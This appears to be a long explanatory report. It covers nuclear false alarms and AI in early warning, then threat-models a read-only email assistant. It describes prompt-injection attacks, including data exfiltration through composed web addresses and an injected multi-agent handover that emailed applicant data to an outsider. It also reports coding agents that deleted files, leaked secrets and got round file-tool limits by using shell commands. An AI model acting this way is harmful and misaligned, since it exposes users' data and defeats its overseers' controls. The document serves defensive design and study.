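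Other accounts are more alarming. According to a National Security Archive summary of later documents, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles. Former CIA director Robert Gates wrote in a 1996 memoir, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), that national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was told first of 250 missiles and then of 2,200. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and was a minute away from phoning him when Odom called to say that other sensors had detected nothing. Brown wrote his memo in the same month as the false alarm, so it is probably more reliable than a second-hand memory, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

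A worn-out 46-cent chip caused the June 1980 alarms. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June, the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos, and bomber crews ran to their planes and started the engines.

Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors themselves showed no missiles, and the numbers differed between posts and didn't follow the pattern of an attack. An airborne command post in the Pacific still took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, because its crew was following the procedure for a threat assessment. NORAD reproduced the fault on 6 June while looking for its cause, and the bomber crews started their engines again. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980),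 a program change meant to recognise the error didn't immediately do so.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly. According to the National Security Archive's summary, political scientist Scott Sagan objected that officers might have been jumpier if the false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The incidents can't show whether he is right, but in each one the safeguard was people comparing sources, and it worked.

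### The Soviet alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and several more a few minutes later. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs the incident from interviews and memoirs, since almost no documents are available. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found no fault. But the visual picture from the satellites didn't confirm a launch, and Petrov reported the alarm as false.

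Petrov reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely and that a real one would involve far more missiles. He also knew that the system, which had formally entered service only nine months earlier, was unreliable. Investigators reportedly found that its software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and Soviet radars could have confirmed an attack only late in the missile's flight.

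Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig agrees that his judgement was right but thinks war was extremely unlikely in any case. The alarm had already gone up the chain of command automatically, and several other command centres would have assessed it. Even if those centres had believed it, the leadership would at most have sent a preliminary command, which made a launch physically possible without ordering one. The Soviet plan was then to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

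The Soviet Union could wait because it planned to retaliate with whatever survived. One document suggests its military expected to lose about 85% of its mobile launchers and still be able to destroy 80 targets in the United States. Russia's published doctrine has since moved towards firing on a warning alone. The 2020 version allows nuclear use after "reliable data" on a missile launch against Russia or its allies, and the 2024 version adds a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig notes the change may be meant to keep attackers uncertain, and that Russia's actual procedures may not have changed much.

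### What AI would change

AI could reduce some kinds of false alarm. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Software like this might have recognised the falling rocket in October 1979. Agahi adds that AI could spot unusual readings from a faulty sensor.

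The simulated attack in November 1979 would be a harder test. No country has data from a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to train a model on missile tests, exercises and simulations. A model that learned about attacks from simulations might be especially confident that another simulation was real. It would do better if it also received the data from the satellites and radars, which showed no attack.

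Officers caught the errors in 1979 and 1980 by comparing NORAD's processed display with data directly from the sensors. If they saw only an AI system's combined assessment of all the sources, they would lose this check. The random twos in the 1980 missile counts also looked wrong, but a language model could turn the same bad data into a clear and plausible paragraph. Automation bias would make that paragraph harder to reject.

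Faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide. If a submarine-launched missile takes ten minutes to arrive, cutting the analysis from four minutes to one would leave them nine minutes instead of six. But the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that AI-enabled warfare will shorten the time for human judgement, because everything else will also move faster. The three extra minutes help only if leaders use them to check the warning, and a military that values speed may plan to respond three minutes sooner instead.

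### When sensors threaten a second strike

States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, or by hiding them on submarines and mobile launchers. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argue that accurate weapons have made hardening less effective and that better remote sensing has made hiding harder. They conclude that technology is eroding the basis of nuclear deterrence.

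Better sensing could raise an attacker's chance *d* of finding and destroying each of a state's launchers. If the state has *N* launchers, the expected number of survivors is *N*(1 − *d*). If the launchers' fates are independent, the chance that none survives is *d*ᴺ.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Survivors out of 20 | Chance that none of 20 survives | Survivors out of 200 | Chance that none of 200 survives |
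|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3 | 4% | 30 | Practically zero |
| 95% | 1 | 36% | 10 | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% | 2 | 13% |

Better sensing threatens small arsenals much more than large ones. Launchers' chances of survival aren't independent, since a single new or broken sensor could determine whether all of them are found.

A state that fears losing its weapons could move them out of their bases, where accidents and theft are harder to prevent. It could let lower-ranking officers order a launch in case the leaders die, or plan to fire at the first warning. Defense Priorities describes an argument that smaller nuclear states have an incentive to use their weapons early and massively, before they lose them. In each case the sensor has only collected data, but a false alarm has become more dangerous.

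The theory has some historical support. Soviet leaders feared a strike that would kill them before they could retaliate, so their military built a system called Perimeter, which could send launch orders directly to missile silos. Officers at a reserve command post could order the launch themselves under certain conditions, including nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the loss of the leadership. Podvig writes that Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode but never operated the system that way. This shows that fear of a first strike can lead a state to delegate launch authority, although Soviet leaders feared missiles as well as sensors.

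Geist and Lohn's RAND study *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) drew on workshops with experts and considered two uses of AI that don't require it to control a weapon: finding and targeting weapons, and advising leaders on whether to escalate. According to its abstract, quoted by OODA Loop, AI could worsen nuclear instability by 2040 even with modest technical progress, partly because of how adversaries may perceive its capabilities. A state can't inspect its rival's software, so it may disperse its missiles in response to a tracking system that doesn't work. Wikipedia readers similarly changed their habits when they heard about surveillance, whether or not anyone was watching them.

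NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic view in which even a small chance of retaliation deters attack, so a vulnerable arsenal does not necessarily invite one. In the table, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 launchers would still expect two to survive. Few leaders would risk retaliation against their own cities from those two launchers, but the argument is weaker if they believe they are about to be attacked anyway.

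### Whether anyone can track submarines

Missile submarines matter most to this debate because they are the hardest weapons to find. Half an hour after being detected, a submarine moving at 5 knots (9.3 km an hour) could be anywhere in an area of about 67 square kilometres. After a day, the area would be about 155,000 square kilometres, slightly larger than Bangladesh. An attacker would therefore have to follow every submarine at sea almost continuously, or find them all again just before attacking.

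In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Snyder and Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid basis for thinking that American missile submarines are becoming vulnerable. They say this omission casts doubt on whether there is a new era for the United States. This objection is strong against the broadest version of the argument, but it concerns only one country's fleet. Submarines that are noisier, or that must pass through narrow waters near a rival's sensors, could be easier to follow.

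AI can help pick out a faint signal from noise, so old estimates of what a given set of sensors can detect may be too low. But it can't recover a signal that never reached a sensor. Whether the oceans are becoming transparent therefore depends on how many sensors states deploy, how well those sensors work and how quiet submarines become. Much of this information is secret.

### Surveillance that makes war less likely

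Better sensors can also help prevent war. In the early 1960s, the radars watching for Soviet missiles gave the United States about 15 minutes of warning. Infrared satellites later raised this to 25 to 30 minutes, according to the National Security Archive, though missiles from nearby submarines still left much less time. During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the same satellites showed no launches, which helped officers dismiss the alarms.

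The extra time allowed more checking, but it also made it more practical to fire American missiles before Soviet ones could hit them, and planners added this option to the nuclear war plan. Odom argued against it in a 1979 memo, published by the National Security Archive (2019), saying that warning systems were too unreliable to show whether American missiles were really under attack. Soviet satellites brought less benefit because, as Podvig explains, they could independently confirm an attack but couldn't give leaders significantly more time.

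Surveillance can also calm false fears. Many Americans in the late 1950s believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed it had only a few. States later used satellites to check that rivals kept to arms treaties. SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence, strategic stability and nuclear risk* (2020) discusses machine learning as a tool for such verification. Geist and Lohn's study also allowed that AI could improve stability by making intelligence more accurate, according to Space War's *By 2040 artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability*.

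The same photograph can help count launchers for a treaty or target them. An inspector can usually work with an image that is weeks old, but an attacker needs to know where a mobile launcher is now. States could therefore share delayed images for verification without revealing their launchers' current positions. This wouldn't stop either side from collecting live images for itself.

### What promises of human control cover

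In 2024, US president Joe Biden and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After the two met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, as Lawder and Chiacu reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

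Bessent said that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge of military AI will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

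None of these statements, as reported, mentions warning or intelligence systems. An AI system that wrongly reported to a president that 200 missiles were incoming would comply with all of them, as long as the president gave the order to retaliate. Retired lieutenant general Jack Shanahan calls the 2024 agreement an important starting point. But in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026), he warns that the greatest risks may come from AI shaping what commanders believe and speeding up their decisions, rather than from AI controlling weapons.

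The Arms Control Association calls the principle of human control necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions or on a way to hold each other to it. It proposes a formal commitment by the major nuclear powers and technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Although a firebreak would stop a program from issuing an order, the program's output could still persuade a person to issue one.

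The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for every nuclear-armed country to review its safeguards with AI in mind. Such a review could look for measures like the fixes made after June 1980. NORAD changed its test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and added a screen showing what it was sending to the other command posts. Under most conditions, duty officers at the bomber command also had to compare NORAD's report with direct sensor data before alerting crews. A similar rule for AI would require officers to see the sensor data alongside the system's assessment, and to get confirmation from a second kind of sensor before raising the readiness of nuclear forces. A country could adopt this rule without a treaty, but the comparison would take up some of the few minutes available in a real attack.

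## How to include these channels in a threat model

American bomber command began checking NORAD's reports against direct sensor data only after false alarms had twice sent crews running to their planes. A threat model is a way to find such safeguards in advance. It lists how a system could cause harm, or help somebody else cause it, and what its owner will do about each possibility. For a passive system, the work has five steps:

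1. Draw the system's boundary wide enough to include the software that displays its output, its logs, the people and programs that receive its reports, and bystanders.
2. List every point where the system touches something inside that boundary.
3. For each point, ask whom it affects, how much can pass or change in an hour, whether anyone can undo it, and who would notice.
4. Rate the whole session, meaning all the tools and data that one run of the model can combine.
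5. Choose controls and write down the risk that remains.

### An inbox assistant, rated by its permissions

Suppose a company gives each of its 2,000 employees an assistant that reads their email, answers questions about it and looks things up on the web. It can't send, move or delete mail. If a message looks like invoice fraud, the assistant alerts the finance team, which then holds payments to the supplier named in the message.

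An assessor who judged the assistant by its permissions would find read-only tools for searching mail and fetching web pages, and an alert tool that only adds a notification. The assistant might well score E.0 on the efficacy matrix. The software around the model might also let it use both read-only tools without asking anyone. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that GitHub's Copilot Chat already works this way in one popular code editor. It makes read-only calls by itself and asks for approval before making others.

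### Drawing the boundary and listing the contacts

The company's diagram of the assistant probably shows a model, a mailbox and a web tool. It should also show the window that displays the answers, the model provider, the stored transcripts, the websites, the finance team and the suppliers. It should include people who write to the employees too, because the assistant reads their messages even if they don't know it exists.

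A tool's code can add undocumented contacts. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool whose description mentions only that it writes a file, but whose code also reports the tool's name and the amount of text to a metrics service. The paper proposes analysing the code automatically to list every such effect, then confining those effects at run time. This would suit tools whose code the company can inspect. For a tool on somebody else's server, the company would also need proof that the server runs the code that was analysed.

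When listing contacts, it helps to assume the worst about the model. Microsoft suggests that anything an agent can do for its user could also happen through the model's mistake or an attacker's prompt injection. The table applies this to the inbox assistant before the company adds any controls. It assumes that:

- each employee receives 50 emails in an eight-hour day, so the company receives 100,000;
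- one email in 10,000 is fraudulent, and the assistant catches 90% of those but also flags 0.1% of honest emails;
- each assistant can open 60 web pages an hour, with addresses of up to 2,000 characters.

| Contact | Whom it affects | How much | Can anyone undo it? | Who would notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses it requests, and images its answers load | Employees and everyone who writes to them | About 20,000 words an hour from each mailbox | No | Probably nobody |
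| Load on websites | Owners and readers of small sites | 2,000 requests at once if an email to all staff contains a link | Yes, the site recovers | The site's owner |
| Stored transcripts | Employees and everyone who writes to them | Text from up to 12,500 emails an hour | Not once they leak | Someone who checks the access log |
| False alerts | Suppliers and the finance team | About 12 held payments an hour | Mostly, by paying late | The unpaid supplier |
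| Missed alerts | The company | About one fraud a day | Seldom | The real supplier, weeks later |
| Summaries | Employees and anyone relying on them | Every summary they read | Depends on the decision | An employee who opens the original |

The assistant has no body, so physical presence needs no row. The figure of 20,000 words comes from 60 addresses of 2,000 characters each, at about six characters a word. Each day the assistant would catch nine frauds and flag about 100 legitimate emails, so only about 8% of the alerts would be true.

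A session should get the rating of its worst row. Averaging the ratings would let a harmless load on websites offset a leak of private mail.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) offers three useful terms. An agent's reachable surface is everything it can read, change or contact, and its effective blast radius is the harm still possible once the controls are working. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious thing it can finish before someone else has to make a decision. For the inbox assistant, that is delivering private mail to a stranger's server. The guide also warns that a person who approves outgoing messages can't undo a sensitive read, or stop the data from leaving by another permitted route.

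### Rating the session with the Rule of Two

Because the risk comes from how an agent's tools combine, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits the combination. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes input that an attacker could have written;
- **B:** it can reach private data or sensitive systems;
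- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

The properties closely match Willison's lethal trifecta, except that C also includes changing things. Like any assistant that reads a mailbox, this one has A and B. Whether it has C depends on how the assessor classifies web requests. An assessor who counts fetching a page as reading would find only two properties and pass the assistant. If the assessor instead treats the address as an outgoing message, the assistant has all three and needs a person's approval or a redesign. Meta seems to take the second view, since the travel assistant in its example isn't allowed to visit addresses it composes itself.

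The company could give mail and the web separate sessions. The mail session would have A and B but no web access. The web session would have A and C, and no company data beyond what the employee typed into it. Meta also allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session. The assistant could research a supplier online, permanently switch off its web access, and then open the supplier's emails. A prompt injection from a web page might still be in the model's context, but it could not send the emails out. The injection could still trigger a false alert to the finance team.

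The rule takes minutes to apply and needs no special software. But it covers only the most serious results of prompt injection, and Meta says it isn't enough to deal with an agent's own mistakes or misinformation in its answers. For the inbox assistant, the rule does nothing to reduce website load and does little about stored transcripts, missed alerts or accidental errors in summaries.

### Information-flow control

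Separate sessions would also block harmless requests, such as looking up the opening hours of a restaurant mentioned in an email. Information-flow control is more selective. It labels each piece of data, carries the labels over to anything made from that data, and checks them before each tool call.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues built a system for Microsoft called FIDES, which puts two kinds of label on data (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). An integrity label records whether an outsider could have written the data. A confidentiality label lists who may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one email, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. FIDES blocks data from being sent anywhere that someone not on the list could read it. It can also block a consequential action if untrusted text influenced the decision to take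 it.

Under these rules, a web address that the inbox assistant composed after reading private mail would be labeled private. The web tool sends addresses to strangers, so the software would block the request even if the model followed the injected instructions.

FIDES is designed to avoid labelling everything private or untrusted as soon as the agent opens one email. The model that plans the work receives only a placeholder for the email. A separate model with no tools can read the text and return a summary, which FIDES also stores behind a placeholder.

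Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with prompt injections hidden in the data. Without checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent. None succeeded against either the basic agent or FIDES when the checks were on. The table shows how many ordinary tasks the agents completed without attacks. All the agents used GPT-4o.

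| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The loss of usefulness is large, but part of it comes from the model. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. FIDES fails other tasks by design. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what an attacker would want it to do.

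CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is stricter about planning. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, with no tools, reads the untrusted text and fills in the values the program needs. A malicious email can therefore change a summary, but it can't add a step that opens a web page.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL on groups of agents that give each other tasks. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. Without it, nearly all the successful attacks were on two older models, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5, though the researchers caution that attacks designed for a particular model might do better. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two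 strongest models. The researchers hadn't switched on CaMeL's rules about where data may go, so the results show how well it protects an agent's plan, not how well it stops leaks within that plan.

The attacks that still worked exploited the handover between agents. In a demonstration, one agent read a database of job applicants that contained a prompt injection. A coordinating agent put a summary of the data into its instructions to a third agent, which treated the whole text as its user's words and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Passing instructions and data separately brought the attack success rate to zero but lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points. The inbox company would need a similar separation if it replaced its finance team with a payment agent.

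Information-flow control can also reduce the number of approvals people have to give. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals an agent needed across the AgentDojo tasks it completed. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48. Asking only when an action broke a rule reduced this to 32, and FIDES reduced it to 19, with similar completion rates.

These guarantees depend on correct labels. FIDES has been available as an experimental feature of Microsoft's software for building agents since May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that data from an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label the mail tool, the software would let private mail through. The post recommends FIDES where private data could leave through a public outlet. A web tool is such an outlet, so the recommendation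 covers a read-only assistant that has one and can read private data. A developer could easily miss this, because the post also suggests doing without FIDES when an agent has no privileged tools, since the worst outcome is then a wrong answer.

Information can also leak when the labels are correct. FIDES doesn't cover what an observer can learn from the order of an agent's tool calls, their timing or the length of its network messages. A company can also choose to let yes-or-no answers drawn from restricted text influence later actions, because each carries at most 1 bit. Thirty such answers could carry 30 bits, enough to single out one person among a billion.

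Larger groups of agents are harder to supervise. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that dividing work among more agents keeps restrictive labels from spreading as far, but the number of links to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 links and twenty have 190. Giving sensitive tools to only a few agents can reduce the overall loss of usefulness.

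### Analysing alerts with STPA

Labels can stop the assistant from sending mail to a stranger, but not from sending a wrong alert to the finance team, which is entitled to receive alerts. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that the engineer Nancy Leveson developed for finding hazards, suits this problem better. The *STPA Handbook* explains that the method assumes accidents can result from interactions between components even if none of them has failed.

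In STPA, the analyst identifies the losses to prevent, draws who controls what and what information each controller receives, finds the control actions that could be unsafe, and works out what might cause them (Thomas, 2020, *STPA Introduction*). A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on its picture of the situation, and accidents often happen when that picture is wrong. A passive system helps form that picture, so the analyst includes it even though it controls nothing. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists missing feedback, delayed feedback and wrong outside information among the possible causes of an unsafe action.

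At the inbox company, the finance team is the controller and holding a payment is the control action. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* describes four ways a control action can be hazardous, and the table applies them to this case.

| Hazard | What the finance team does | How the assistant could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes a necessary action | Pays a fraudster | It sends no alert, and the team has come to rely on alerts |
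| Somebody takes an unsafe action | Holds an honest supplier's payment | It sends a false alert |
| The action comes too early or too late | Holds the payment after the money has gone | It reads the email after the day's payments |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | Keeps holding a payment after the alert turns out to be false | Its correction goes to someone else, or nobody reads it |

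The last row resembles the Kenwood High School case, where a principal missed the cancellation of a gun alert. That system would have passed a permission check, but STPA would have prompted someone to ask what happens if a cancellation doesn't arrive.

Analysts then invert each hazard to get a requirement. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) does this for frontier AI, and one of its requirements is that safeguards must always match or exceed a model's actual capabilities and autonomy. At the inbox company, the requirement could be that nobody holds a payment before reading the original email.

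STPA doesn't estimate how likely each failure is, so the company still needs figures such as the share of alerts that are true (8%). It also takes time and depends on the analyst knowing who really makes the decisions. If the finance team's temporary staff release payments without telling anyone, a diagram based on the official procedure won't include them.

### Impact measures

Researchers have also tried to build a limit on side effects into an agent's goal. The agent loses points for changing the world more than its task requires, so its designers don't have to list every object it shouldn't break.

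Relative reachability, proposed by Krakovna and colleagues in 2018, penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach. It compares the current situation *c* with a baseline *b*, such as how things would be if the agent had done nothing:

penalty = average over all situations *s* of max(*R*(*b*, *s*) − *R*(*c*, *s*), 0)

Here *R*(*x*, *s*) measures how easily the agent could get from *x* to *s*, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (immediate). Breaking a vase brings a penalty because the agent can no longer reach situations where the vase is intact. Moving the vase brings little or no penalty because the agent can move it back.

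Suppose an agent could delete a file or leak a password, and nobody could reverse either. There are four possible situations, because the file may exist or not and an outsider may know the password or not. If we count only whether a situation is reachable, the agent can reach all four at first. After leaking the password, it can reach only the two in which the outsider knows it, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. Deleting the file carries the same penalty. But if the designer's model of the world includes only the file, the leak changes nothing in the model, so its penalty is zero.

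Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, gives the agent a set of extra goals that it isn't supposed to pursue. The penalty for an action *a* in situation *s* depends on how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve them:

penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, no action)|

*Q*ᵢ is how well the agent could do on extra goal *i* from then on. The formula uses the absolute difference, so it penalises gains in ability as well as losses. This should discourage an agent from gathering power its task doesn't need, a behaviour that relative reachability ignores. But sending a password to an outsider mainly changes what the outsider can do. Unless one of the extra goals depends on the password staying secret, the agent's abilities stay the same and the penalty is zero.

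Like the delay caused by the museum robot, both measures also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting situation, the inbox assistant could lose points because an employee deleted an email. If the baseline is inaction, a missed fraud alert carries no penalty, because sending no alert matches the baseline. But missed alarms may be a monitor's most serious failures.

Researchers have tested these measures mostly in small grid worlds and games, where a program can list the possible situations or learn them by trial and error. Nobody could list every situation an email might lead to, but a company can still ask the questions behind the measures. The channel table's column on undoing effects is a rough version of relative reachability, and the assessor should write down the baseline.

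### Controls for the inbox assistant and the risk left

| Contact | Control | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses and images | Block web requests influenced by private mail unless the employee approves the exact address; load no outside images | An employee approves a bad address; a few bits leak through the choice or timing of requests |
| Load on websites | Fetch each public page once an hour for the whole company | Pages may be an hour out of date |
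| Stored transcripts | Delete them after seven days and keep only a list of the sites contacted | Text from up to 500,000 emails is in storage at any time |
| False alerts | A clerk reads the original email before holding a payment | Clerks may become careless, since most alerts are false |
| Missed alerts | Phone suppliers about every change of bank details, with or without an alert | Fraud that doesn't involve a change of details |
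| Summaries | Link each statement to the email it came from | Employees may not open the link |

Information-flow control is the main defence in the first row. Address-based defences could replace some of the approvals, for example by letting the assistant open pages that a crawler has already recorded.

Deleting transcripts after a week limits what a thief could get to text from five working days of email, or 2% of what a year's transcripts would contain. If checking an alert takes three minutes, the clerks will spend about five and a half hours a day on 109 alerts. Alerting only on emails that mention new bank details would take less of their time but would miss other kinds of fraud.

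With these controls, the assistant can no longer send the contents of a mailbox to a stranger without someone's approval. The worst outcome is now probably that an employee believes a misleading summary. The company may accept this risk for everyday mail but not for its legal department's mail.

### What read-only status buys

Read-only access already stops the assistant from deleting mail, paying invoices or writing to an employee's contacts, so none of the controls has to. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing access to files. Of these, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Where they could tell what the agent had done, 44% of cases involved overwriting or otherwise writing to files, 39% deleting them, and 17% leaking secrets. Enforced read-only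 access would therefore have prevented about 83% of those cases.

Agents have wiped whole drives and erased home directories, which a read-only agent can't do. In 40% of the cases where the researchers knew whether the files were recoverable, some or all of the data was lost for good. These losses are a strong argument for removing write access wherever an agent can do its job without it.

The 83% is probably too high as a share of all harm, because people notice a missing file more easily than a leak. Zhong and colleagues found that cases the affected user never noticed typically involved silent theft of passwords or keys, and came to light through security researchers. If people reported every overwrite and deletion but only one leak in five, there would be 85 leaks for every 83 overwrites and deletions, and read-only access would prevent about half of the harm. The study also covers coding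 agents, which have to write files to be useful, so read-only access would have prevented most of their work too.

The restriction also has to be enforced. In 77 of the 290 reports, agents could get around limits on their file tools by running commands in a shell, a program that runs other programs. For example, an agent that wasn't allowed to delete a file with one tool could delete it with a shell command. The operating system can close this gap by blocking all writes from the agent, but an instruction or a "read-only" label can't.

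Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that treats reading as a harder problem than writing. It lets an agent change files freely but keeps the changes separate until the user accepts them, so deletions are reversible. It asks the user before the agent reads a sensitive file, because nobody can undo a read. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. Of the six coding agents whose safeguards the researchers compared, three allow reads of a project's files but ask about writes, and the other three allow both.

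### When to stop

An analyst who tried to trace every side effect of an AI system would never finish. For example, the computers running the inbox assistant warm the air around them, and a supplier that is paid late may pay its own suppliers late. This could be a reason to go back to checking permissions.

A better answer is to follow each channel from one affected party to the next, and stop when three conditions hold:

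- **Scale:** the effect in the worst hour is smaller than the variation that party copes with on an ordinary day.
- **Reversibility:** somebody would notice the effect and could undo it before it spread.
- **Copies:** both of these remain true if every identical copy of the system does the same thing at once.

The growth of the company's own access logs needs little analysis. If all 2,000 assistants make 60 requests an hour and each request adds a 200-byte line, the logs grow by 24 megabytes an hour, and an administrator can delete old entries. Late payments need one more step of analysis, because a small supplier might be unable to pay its staff. Leaked mail fails the reversibility condition however little of it leaks, so the company has to add a control or have a named person accept the remaining risk.

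The number of copies can change the result even if the software stays the same. If an email to all staff links to a small website that can produce 40 pages a second, 2,000 assistants fetching the page without a shared cache will keep the site busy for 50 seconds. If a popular newsletter with the same link reaches all two million assistants the vendor has sold, the site will need almost 14 hours to answer. A customer analysing only its own 2,000 copies would not discover this, so the vendor has to do that part of the analysis.

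Identical copies also tend to fail together, as the computers running CrowdStrike's software did. The assistants all use the same model and instructions, so a malicious email that fools one may fool most of the others. If the email instead had an independent 1% chance of fooling each assistant, sending it to every employee would fool about 20 assistants.

The thresholds are still a matter of judgement, and a website's owner might set them lower than the company would. The company should repeat the analysis when it adds a tool, sends the reports to someone new or greatly increases the number of copies. The rule can also miss effects that are tiny in any one hour but add up, such as clerks gradually ceasing to read the emails behind the alerts. Planted false alerts, like the weapon images that airports add to X-ray scans, would help reveal this.
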